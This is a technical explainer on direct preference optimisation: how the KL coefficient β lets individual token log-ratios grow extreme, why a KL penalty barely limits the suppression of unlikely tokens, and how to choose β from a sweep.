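# Token-level overoptimisation in direct preference optimisation when the KL penalty is weak

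## What DPO trains and what the KL coefficient does

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, where a person or another model judged the chosen one better. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to score responses and then tune the language model to score well. Instead of a separate reward model, DPO uses a frozen reference model, usually the starting point of the tuning, and a coefficient β that sets how strongly training should hold the model near that reference.

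*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, July 2024) reports that as the KL coefficient β shrinks, the tuned model gives a small set of tokens (words or word fragments) probabilities very far from the reference model's. As an example of the scale, it gives a fall in probability by a factor of about 22,000. The models' answers got worse or collapsed at about the same values of β, and Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that these extreme token probabilities are part of the reason.

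### Token probabilities and log-ratios

At each step, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which gives every token a probability above zero and makes the probabilities add up to one. The software draws a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws the token that ends the response.

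The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Hundreds of factors below one multiply to a vanishingly small number, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here π is a model viewed as a distribution over responses. This is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

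What matters for DPO is how each probability compares with the reference model's. The token log-ratio is

$$\ell_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

with the trained model on top, and the response log-ratio ℓ(y) is the sum of these terms over the response. The logarithms are natural ones and their unit is the nat. A log-ratio of 0 means no change, 0.69 means twice as likely, and −10 means about 22,000 times less likely. Because the response log-ratio is a plain sum, very different changes can give the same total. Two hundred tokens that each lost 0.05 nats add up to −10, and so do 199 tokens that did not move and one that lost all ten.

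Averaging the response log-ratio ℓ(y) over many responses gives a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Reverse KL averages ℓ(y) over the trained model's samples, while forward KL averages −ℓ(y) over the reference model's samples. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the training data can give a rough estimate of the forward KL. If the reference model was fine-tuned on the chosen responses, those responses resemble its samples, so minus their average log-ratio approximates the forward KL.

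The reverse KL, which RLHF penalises, changes much less than the forward KL when a token is heavily suppressed. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 1% at one step, and training lowers its log-probability by ten nats while the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion. The reverse KL at that step is about 0.01 nats, and it would stay there if the token fell by another twenty nats, because it is an average over the trained model's outputs, which almost never include the token. The forward KL is about 0.09 nats and grows with every further nat of suppression.

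### The objective that DPO starts from

For a reward r(x, y), the score of a response, the RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})$$

The coefficient β sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence. Multiplying the reward and β by the same positive factor leaves the best policy unchanged, as noted in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), so only their ratio matters. A β of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. In DPO, the preference model described below sets that scale.

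The objective has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Define a candidate policy by reweighting the reference:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Put this into the objective and the reference model cancels:

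$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the unique best policy.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and renormalises. When β is very large, the multipliers are all close to one and the model stays close to the reference. As β falls, probability concentrates on high-reward responses, and with no KL term it goes entirely to the best-scoring one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse. The log-odds between any two responses shift from their reference value by the reward difference divided by β. Halving β doubles this shift, so small values can produce very large log-ratios.

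### From the objective to the loss

DPO needs one more ingredient, a model of how rewards turn into choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the probability that a judge picks y_w over y_l depend only on the reward gap:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero gives a coin toss, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of three gives 95%.

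Now subtract the solved-for reward of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. The term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both and drops out. This is the step that makes DPO practical, because nobody could compute a sum over all possible responses. What remains is β times the difference of the two response log-ratios under the optimal policy. Insert that into the Bradley–Terry formula, put the model in training in place of the unknown optimum, and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's actual choice:

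$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)$$

The quantity m is the margin. The loss is the average of this expression over the dataset, and computing it doesn't require sampling from the model.

The product βℓ(y) replaces the reward and is called the implicit reward. Since ℓ(y) is a sum over tokens, the implicit reward splits into token terms βℓ_t. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that, for an optimal policy, βℓ_t equals the token's own reward plus the change in the value of everything that can still follow. A token can therefore have a very negative log-ratio because it is bad in itself or because it rules out better continuations.

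The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A network with finitely many parameters can represent only some of the possible reward functions, according to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025). According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is tiny, which matters when interpreting extreme values at rare tokens.

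### One pair by hand

In this example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?", the chosen response is "Canberra." and the rejected response is "Sydney." The probabilities below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Response | Token | Reference | Trained | Token log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Canberra | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| Chosen | full stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Chosen | end marker | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.69 |
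| Rejected | Sydney | 0.40 | 0.04 | −2.30 |
| Rejected | full stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Rejected | end marker | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.69 |

The log-ratios are −0.51 for the chosen response and −3.00 for the rejected one, so the margin is 2.48. The probability of the chosen response has fallen from 0.36 to 0.216, yet the loss has gone down. The probability of the end marker has halved in both responses, so this change cancels out of the margin and does not affect the loss on this pair.

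Before training every log-ratio is zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, at any β. After training it depends heavily on β, although the model in the table is the same:

| β | β × margin | Loss | Weight σ(−βm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.080 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.577 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.681 | 0.49 |

The last column shows how strongly the pair still influences training. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −βσ(−βm). The leading β scales every pair's gradient equally, and optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used in the original DPO experiments, largely cancel such a common factor. The weight σ(−βm) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. At β = 1 this pair has little influence left, while at β = 0.01 it has almost as much as it did at the start.

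The DPO paper's experiments included a naive version of the method, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without DPO's weight on each example. This version could make the language model degenerate, which is a concern for DPO when β is tiny. The weight then hardly moves from one half until the margin is of the order of 1/β, so for a long stretch of training DPO behaves much like the naive version. This is an inference from the formula, and the experiments did not test it.

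### What the loss leaves open

According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the KL penalty enters the DPO loss only implicitly, through the reference model. The loss is computed without samples from the trained model, so training never measures the reverse KL that the derivation was meant to limit. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) contrasts DPO with a method whose quadratic loss discourages log-ratios from straying far, and finds that minimising DPO's loss on a finite dataset does not discourage this.

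The loss depends only on the margin, so subtracting five nats from the log-probabilities of both responses in the example would leave it unchanged. The lost probability would move to other responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a reference model that gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a single training preference for B over A. Training could end at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, for example, or at 0.23, 0.47 and 0.30. B is twice as probable as A in both cases, so the margin (0.98) and the loss are the same. But the first outcome more than doubles the probability of C, even though the data contain nothing about C.

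In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the derivation relies on an unstated assumption that the optimal policy gives the chosen response the higher probability, and that DPO and RLHF diverge when this fails. The algebra does not seem to need this assumption, because the substitution is an identity that holds whichever response the optimal policy makes more probable. They are right, though, that if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, training can lower the loss while that response stays more probable. The RLHF optimum would also leave it more probable, as they acknowledge. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Liu and colleagues trained at β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked the better response first in 71.8% of validation pairs, while the model's own probabilities did so in 49.5%.

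### Overoptimisation, with and without a reward model

By 2022, people who tuned language models with reinforcement learning knew that optimising too hard against a reward model made the answers worse, but human labels were too expensive for anyone to measure the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

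As the proxy score kept rising, the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the reverse KL from the starting model and a and b are fitted constants. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, which β controls in DPO, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. Increasing the penalty therefore acted much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. It also comes from reinforcement learning, so it would need to be tested in DPO.

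Gao's proxy reward model stayed frozen while the language model changed. DPO has no separate reward model for the training to exploit, and an implicit reward takes the proxy's place. This implicit reward and the policy share the same weights, so every update changes both, and the number that steadily improves during training is the loss on the preference pairs. The original DPO paper ends with the questions of how overoptimisation would appear in this setting and whether a slight late drop in one of its own win-rate curves was already a case of it.

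In a 2024 scaling-law study, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with DPO and two related methods on Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three model sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The runs with the weakest constraint peaked after about a quarter of the first pass through the data, then declined while their divergence kept increasing. Gao's curve fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the results don't strongly support either exact shape. The study also used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for those of human readers, and its main results come from one summarisation dataset.

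In summarisation experiments, how accurately DPO's implicit reward ranked the preference pairs had little or no relation to the quality of the model's summaries. The loss was no better a guide, so someone watching a training run could not rely on either metric to judge summary quality.

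## Working out how large log-ratios can grow at a given β

The loss formula is enough to estimate how far training will push the margin of a preference pair, although the loss is a poor guide to the quality of a model's answers. The estimate needs only β and some idea of how consistently judges prefer the chosen response. Predicting how far a single token's log-ratio will move is harder, because the same margin can come from many small shifts or a few very large ones.

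### The margin at which the push fades

For one pair the loss is −log σ(βm), which is the same as log(1 + e^(−βm)). Its derivative is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm}=-\frac{\beta\,e^{-\beta m}}{1+e^{-\beta m}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The minus sign means that a larger margin always lowers the loss, so training keeps raising the margin. At βm = 4 the weight σ(−βm) is 0.018, about 2% of its maximum of 1 and 28 times smaller than at the start of training, so it is reasonable to treat the push towards a larger margin as negligible from there. This cut-off is arbitrary, but a stricter one of 1% only raises βm to 4.6.

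That calculation assumes that every judge picks the chosen response. Suppose instead that judges pick it in a share q of comparisons and the other response in the rest. The expected loss is then −q log σ(βm) − (1 − q) log σ(−βm), and its derivative simplifies to β(σ(βm) − q). This is zero when σ(βm) = q, so the best margin is

$$m^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For a pair that judges prefer 75% of the time, the logarithm is log 3, or 1.10. The table gives both margins in nats and shows what the larger one would mean for individual tokens if the two responses had 600 tokens in total.

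| β | Best margin at 75% preference | Margin at βm = 4 | Shift per token if 600 tokens share it equally | Tokens needed if each moves 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 40 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 80 | 0.13 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 55 | 200 | 0.33 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 400 | 0.67 | 40 |
| 0.005 | 220 | 800 | 1.3 | 80 |
| 0.002 | 549 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 200 |

At β = 0.1, the DPO gradient fades after a change in the log-ratios that would barely alter any one token's probability if all the tokens shared it equally. At β = 0.002, the average rejected token would become 28 times less likely even if the change were spread equally.

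The 75% column also gives the exact RLHF optimum, because a 75% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10 and the optimal margin is that gap divided by β. A margin of 110 nats at β = 0.01 therefore follows from the choice of β and is not by itself a malfunction.

With one-sided labels (q = 1), the derivative of the loss is −βσ(−βm). This is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss and there is no best margin. Most preference data are one-sided. Liu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts with four candidate answers each, scored by GPT-4. The top-scoring answer became the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. Each pair has a single verdict, so q is 1 even if GPT-4 would reverse that verdict one time in four.

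In practice, the growth of log-ratios is somewhat limited because all pairs share the model's weights, and contradictory labels on similar pairs push those weights in opposite directions. This limit weakens as the model memorises individual pairs, which is more likely over several passes through the data; Liu and colleagues made three. They also mention IPO, an alternative method whose designers argued that DPO tends to overlook the KL term and overfit. One-sided labels are one way this can happen.

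### A smaller β does not mean smaller updates

The leading β makes the gradients 50 times smaller at β = 0.002 than at 0.1, and under plain gradient descent the model would change much less. But most people train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which largely cancel such a factor, as RMSprop does. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, ḡ, and a running average of its square, v. With learning rate η, the update is

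$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\bar g}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

If every gradient is c times larger, ḡ and √v both grow by the factor c, so c cancels in Adam's update. The cancellation is inexact only because of ε, a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. ε rarely matters here. If the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model has an overall norm of 1, a typical entry is about 10⁻⁵, and cutting it fifty-fold still leaves it more than 20 times larger than ε. Many training recipes clip gradients before Adam, and clipping depends on their absolute size, so it takes effect less often at small β.

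Once the leading β has cancelled, only the one inside the weight σ(−βm) is left. A toy calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose the margin of one pair grows at a speed proportional to its weight, cσ(−βm), where c depends on the learning rate. Solving for the margin after a time t gives

$$\beta m+e^{\beta m}-1=c\,\beta\,t$$

With plain gradient descent, the speed has an extra factor of β, so the right-hand side becomes cβ²t. We give every run the same amount of training, chosen so that the run at β = 0.1 just reaches 40 nats.

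| β | Margin when the optimiser cancels β | Margin under plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 163 | 27 |
| 0.002 | 251 | 6 |

Lowering β at a fixed learning rate makes the model change more when the optimiser cancels the factor of β in the gradient, because the pair keeps increasing the margin for longer. Under plain gradient descent, it would make the model change less. If the weight never fell below one half, the margin in the middle column would reach 288 nats, so the run at β = 0.002 has barely begun to saturate. The run at β = 0.1 is nearly saturated, and taking it from βm = 4 to βm = 8 would need about 50 times as much training as it has already had.

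In real training, thousands of pairs share the same parameters. If the pairs' gradient weights all shrink together, Adam cancels that decline too, with a lag of roughly a thousand steps at its usual settings. Saturation then mainly shifts influence from pairs with large margins to pairs with small ones, and the margins at β = 0.1 may well exceed 40 nats.

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026), a paper that proposes new token weights for DPO, provides some indirect evidence for the cancellation. It varied β from 0.2 to 0.002 with one learning rate and a low-memory version of AdamW, and plain DPO lost almost all its benchmark performance at the bottom of that range. If β had simply scaled the updates, the run at 0.002 would have started with updates a hundred times smaller than the run at 0.2, and the model should have stayed close to its starting point.

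The first table gives the margins at which the loss stops pushing the log-ratios apart. How close a run gets to them depends on its learning rate and number of steps, which vary widely between studies. Dutulescu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ in their sweep, while Im and colleagues settled on values between 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO on models of a similar size. At β = 0.01, a short run with a low learning rate may stop well before 400 nats, so two papers that use the same β may reach different log-ratios.

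### One margin, many ways to reach it

At β = 0.01, a margin of 110 nats gives a loss of 0.287 on a pair, however that margin is distributed, because the margin is a sum over tokens. Training could reach it by changing the log-probability of all 600 tokens in the pair by 0.18 nats each, which makes every chosen token 20% more likely and every rejected token 17% less likely. It could also lower the log-probability of 11 rejected tokens by 10 nats each and leave the other 589 tokens unchanged.

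The slope of the loss is also the same in both cases. With respect to the log-ratio of any single rejected token, it is βσ(−βm), about 0.0025 here, whether that log-ratio has already fallen by ten nats or has not moved, so lowering it by another nat reduces the loss by the same amount.

In the first model, no single generation step has changed much, but in the second, 11 continuations that the reference model allowed now have almost no probability, each in its own context. Both models have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on how easily the network can change each token's probability.

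### Token log-ratios have a ceiling but no floor

A probability cannot exceed one, so a token's log-ratio cannot exceed −log π_ref, where π_ref is the reference model's probability for that token. This upper limit is 0.11 for a reference probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, 3.0 for 0.05 and 9.2 for 0.0001. The log-ratio has no such lower limit, because a softmax can output a probability as close to zero as the logits allow.

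The pair about the capital of Australia shows how this affects short responses. The reference model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.50 and "Sydney" 0.40. Suppose the full stop and the end marker keep their probabilities, so the whole margin has to come from the two city names. "Canberra" can contribute at most 0.69 nats. If judges prefer it 75% of the time and β is 0.1, the best margin is 11 nats, so "Sydney" has to fall by 10.3 nats, to a probability of about 0.000014. At β = 0.01 it has to fall by 109 nats, to around 10⁻⁴⁸. That is smaller than any positive number the common 32-bit format can store, but training software works with logarithms and could still compute the loss.

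The log-ratio of a longer chosen response can rise further, but it is still bounded. If the reference model assigns a 300-token chosen response an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, the response log-ratio can rise by at most 150 nats, and only if the trained model assigns the response probability 1. At β = 0.1, the gradient becomes small at a margin of 40 nats, which could come entirely from the chosen response. At β = 0.01, the corresponding margin is 400 nats, so at least 250 nats would have to come from tokens of the rejected response becoming less likely. The weaker the KL penalty, the larger the share of the margin that has to come from suppressing the rejected response.

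Im and colleagues measured how far single tokens fell in two 7-billion-parameter models that they trained with DPO. Among more than 55,000 tokens for each model, the lowest log-ratio was −22.6 in a Mistral model and −57.4 in an OLMo model. A token could rise by 57.4 nats only if its reference probability were below 10⁻²⁴. They list β = 0.03 among the OLMo model's hyperparameters. At that value, one token at −57.4 nats in a rejected response would alone add 1.7 to βm, more than the total of 1.1 that suits a pair with a 75% preference. The lowest log-ratio is a single observation and may be an outlier, but training did not prevent it.

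### How hard the loss pushes on a rare token

To see why a token can keep falling, start with the logits. If z_j is the logit of token j and p_j its probability, then the log-probability of token y is z_y − log Σ e^(z_j). Its derivative is 1 − p_y with respect to its own logit and −p_j with respect to the logit of every other token. The absolute values of these derivatives add up to

$$(1-p_y)+\sum_{j\neq y}p_j=2(1-p_y)$$

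This sum is the L1 norm of the gradient, and Dutulescu and colleagues derive the same expression for their token weights. For a chosen token, the norm shrinks as the probability approaches one, which slows further increases. For a rejected token, the norm grows as the token becomes less likely and levels off at 2.

If the vocabulary has two tokens and gradient descent acts directly on the logits, the log-probability of the rejected token falls at a speed proportional to 2(1 − p)², where p is the token's probability. This factor is 0.02 at p = 0.9 and almost 2 for a very rare token, so the log-probability falls about a hundred times faster when the token is very rare than when p = 0.9.

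At the first position where the two responses differ, both tokens follow the same text, so their probabilities come from one softmax and the difference of their log-probabilities is z_w − z_l. The gradient of this difference is +1 for the chosen token's logit and −1 for the rejected token's, whatever their probabilities. Training would therefore keep widening the gap between "Canberra" and "Sydney" even after the model had given "Canberra" a probability of 0.9999. Only the weight σ(−βm) slows this down, and a small β delays the slowdown.

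In RLHF, the model learns from its own samples, so the expected gradient on a token's logit is proportional to the token's probability times its reward minus the average reward. This gradient nearly vanishes once the model has almost stopped producing the token. DPO trains on fixed responses, which contain the rejected token however improbable it has become, so each pass through the data lowers its probability again.

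Im and colleagues make a stronger claim about rare tokens. They write the gradient of a token's log-probability as ∇π/π, where π is the token's probability, and conclude that it is inversely proportional to π, so that a token 10⁻⁷ times as likely as the others would dominate the update. They make this claim about the penalty they add to DPO, but the same ratio appears in the gradient of the DPO loss itself. The identity is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because in a softmax ∇π also contains a factor of π. The L1 norm of ∇π with respect to the logits is 2π(1 − π), and dividing by π leaves 2(1 − π), which is less than 2 however rare the token is.

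| Token probability p | 1/p | Gradient of the probability, 2p(1 − p) | Gradient of the log-probability, 2(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.095 | 1.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 |

The logit gradient is 1.8 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 2.0 for a token ten million times less likely. The rarer token's gradient is 11% larger, but it would be ten million times larger if the claim were true.

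Im and colleagues build on a more careful analysis in *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which says that if the denominator dominates the ratio, the gradient shrinks as the token's probability rises. To look for evidence that it does dominate, Yoon and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the model's parameters over the course of training and found a strong negative rank correlation between a token's log-probability and the size of its gradient. They also used Shapley values, which divide credit among several inputs, and attributed more of the variation to the denominator than to the numerator.

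None of this favours 1/p over 2(1 − p), because both fall as the probability rises and a rank correlation depends only on ordering. Yoon and colleagues also found that most tokens have tiny gradients and a few have large ones. The expression 2(1 − p) explains this long tail without gradients exploding at low probabilities, because the model predicts many of the tokens in a fluent text with near certainty, such as the second half of a long word. A token with a probability of 0.999 has a logit gradient of 0.002, about a thousand times smaller than that of a token with a probability of 0.05.

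This argument has a gap, because Yoon and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the parameters, while 2(1 − p) describes the gradient with respect to the logits. As Dutulescu and colleagues point out, rescaling the logit gradient does not determine the size of the parameter gradient. By the chain rule, though, the parameter gradient of a token's log-probability is at most 2(1 − p) times the largest parameter gradient of any single logit at that position. Some positions may be far more sensitive than others, so a rare token at such a position could have a large gradient, but rarity alone cannot multiply the gradient by millions.

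With a gradient of 2(1 − p), a rejected token falls by a roughly constant number of nats for each unit of push, and all the rare tokens in a response receive about the same push. If the gradient grew as 1/p instead, tokens would fall faster and faster as they became less probable, and one rare token could dominate an update. A token's probability is therefore a good way to separate predictable tokens from the rest, as methods that select tokens by confidence do, but it is little help in predicting which improbable tokens will end up at −10 or −50.

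### What a KL penalty limits and what it misses

It might seem that the KL penalty in the RLHF objective would catch these cases if training computed it exactly. But suppressing a token adds very little to the reverse KL, as the earlier example of a 1% token showed, and raising one can add far more. To compare the two, start with a step at which the reference model gives some token a probability of 0.05. Training cuts it by a factor of e¹⁰, to 0.0000023, and the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion, so each becomes about 5% more likely. The two divergences at this step are

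$$\text{reverse KL}\approx 0.0000023\times(-10)+1.0\times\log\frac{1}{0.95}\approx 0.05$$

$$\text{forward KL}\approx 0.05\times 10+0.95\times\log 0.95\approx 0.45$$

Now suppose training raises a different token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5. The log-ratio is smaller, at 8.5 nats, but it dominates the reverse KL.

| Change at one step | Token log-ratio | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
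| 0.05 cut by e¹⁰ | −10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 cut by e³⁰ | −30 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| 0.0001 raised to 0.5 | +8.5 | 3.9 | 0.69 |

If the other tokens share a suppressed token's lost probability in proportion to their reference probabilities, the reverse KL at that step cannot exceed −log(1 − π_ref), however far the token falls. For a token that started at 0.05, this limit is 0.051. Training could therefore suppress such tokens at 76 different steps, to any depth, for the same total KL as the one promoted token. The gap is even wider under the chi-squared penalty that some variants of DPO use in place of the KL, which would be 0.053 for the suppression and about 2,500 for the promotion.

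These reverse KL figures are minimums. Zhang (2026) proves in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that merging all the other tokens into one underestimates the KL divergence by exactly the divergence inside the merged group. If the 0.05 of freed probability all went to one other token that also started at 0.05, that token would double and the reverse KL would be 0.069, which is still tiny next to a ten-nat fall.

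The KL penalty also weakens once the token's probability has fallen far. The derivative of the reverse KL with respect to the token's logit is p(ℓ − KL), where ℓ is the token log-ratio and p the current probability. For the token that started at 0.05, the force pulling it back is strongest after a fall of about one nat, at 0.019 before multiplying by β. After ten nats it is 0.000023, some 800 times weaker. Zhang derives the general result that, compared with a regression on the log-ratios, the gradient of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each outcome's contribution by its likelihood ratio. This does little harm in RLHF, where the push that lowers the token shrinks by the same factor and training leaves the token where it is, but in DPO the downward push stays at full strength.

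Suppose every token has a reference probability of 0.05 and every step counts equally. A 110-nat margin then takes 0.54 nats of reverse KL if it comes from the 600 small shifts, and 0.56 if it comes from the 11 deep cuts. The forward KL is 0.53 nats for the small shifts and 5.0 for the deep cuts. So the reverse KL, like the loss, hardly distinguishes a slightly adjusted model from one with 11 tokens at −10 nats. The deep cuts would count for even less under the real penalty, because it averages over the model's own samples, and a model that has learned to avoid the rejected response rarely reaches the steps where the cuts are.

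Liu and colleagues conclude from their measurements that the KL constraint on whole sequences does not effectively prevent extreme differences at single tokens. The arithmetic supports this conclusion, which would hold even if the constraint worked exactly as the derivation intends. A response-level reverse KL heavily penalises making rare tokens frequent and shifting many likely tokens at once in the sequences the model actually generates, but it puts almost no limit on how far the probability of an unlikely token can fall.

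DPO lacks even that protection because it never computes the reverse KL. For instance, if training suppresses the end marker and the model starts writing much longer answers, the extra text doesn't affect the loss because it isn't in any preference pair.

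## Choosing β from a sweep

The arithmetic so far gives the margins that a value of β allows, but not the point where the model's answers stop improving. To find that point, a developer runs a sweep, training the same model several times with different values of β and comparing the answers.

### Setting up the sweep

The margin at which DPO's gradient fades is proportional to 1/β, so neighbouring values in the grid should differ by roughly the same factor. Liu and colleagues used 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, which is a sensible starting grid for plain DPO. If the best score comes at one end of the grid, the best β may lie beyond it, so the sweep needs another value on that side. It also helps to include a β small enough that the answers clearly get worse, because the drop can be steep and a developer should know how close the chosen value is to it.

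All runs should use the same starting model, reference model, preference pairs, batch size, number of passes through the data and learning rate. The developer should then repeat the sweep at one or two other learning rates, because the best β probably depends on the learning rate.

The score should come from answers the model writes to held-out prompts. The DPO loss is unsuitable because it changes with β even when the model doesn't, as the example about the capital of Australia showed.

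Choosing β by a single average score can also hide a fall in a benchmark that the average leaves out. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) compared DPO checkpoints from different learning rates by their average score on several benchmarks, excluding safety. At all four model sizes, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, DPO raised the final model's overall average but lowered its safety score by between 0.9 and 4.0 points.

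Published studies choose checkpoints in different ways. Zephyr, an open chat model from 2023, uses the last checkpoint because overfitting did not seem to hurt the model. Liu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation pairs. Validation loss is a questionable criterion because it had little to do with summary quality in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues. Selecting by it also means that the models in a sweep may have trained for different lengths of time. A safer approach is to save four or five checkpoints per pass through the data, score the answers from each, and choose β and the checkpoint together.

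The β with the highest win rate should then be tested again on new prompts, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. On a benchmark of 804 prompts, a win rate of 16% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If five settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 1.5 points above the true win rate on average. With 15 settings, it would be about 2.2 points above.

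### Two 7-billion-parameter models

Liu and colleagues examined how β affects the quality of DPO models. They started from two models, a Mistral 7B fine-tuned for Zephyr and a 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model built on Llama 2, and used each as its own reference. They followed Zephyr's recipe of three passes through UltraFeedback with a batch size of 32, but did not state a learning rate of their own.

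They scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with GPT-4's own. The score is the model's win rate in percent. They used the length-controlled version, which corrects for GPT-4's preference for longer answers. Its results have a rank correlation of 0.98 with those of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models.

| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
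|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate |

Zephyr and Tulu 2 had both used β = 0.1, but Liu and colleagues conclude that the best β is much smaller. The Mistral scores moderately support this. The average at 0.02 and 0.01 is about 2.5 points higher than at 0.1 and 0.05, roughly twice the sampling error. But they don't show whether 0.01 or 0.02 is better. Tulu 2 improves by only 1.1 points from 0.1 to 0.02, about one standard error.

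Scores fall more clearly when β is too low. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 left Mistral's score unchanged but took Tulu 2 below its score before DPO, and halving it again made Tulu 2 degenerate. The same β can therefore be best for one model and harmful for another of the same size trained on the same pairs.

Liu and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, which scored 4.82 before DPO. Its scores from β = 0.1 to 0.005 were 4.75, 5.00, 5.89, 4.91 and 5.52, and it degenerated at 0.001. They see the same trend as in the larger models, with the best score again at 0.02. But the standard error is around 0.8 points, so the scores are close to flat and the only clear result is the degeneration at 0.001. The model did not degenerate at β = 0.005, where Tulu 2 did.

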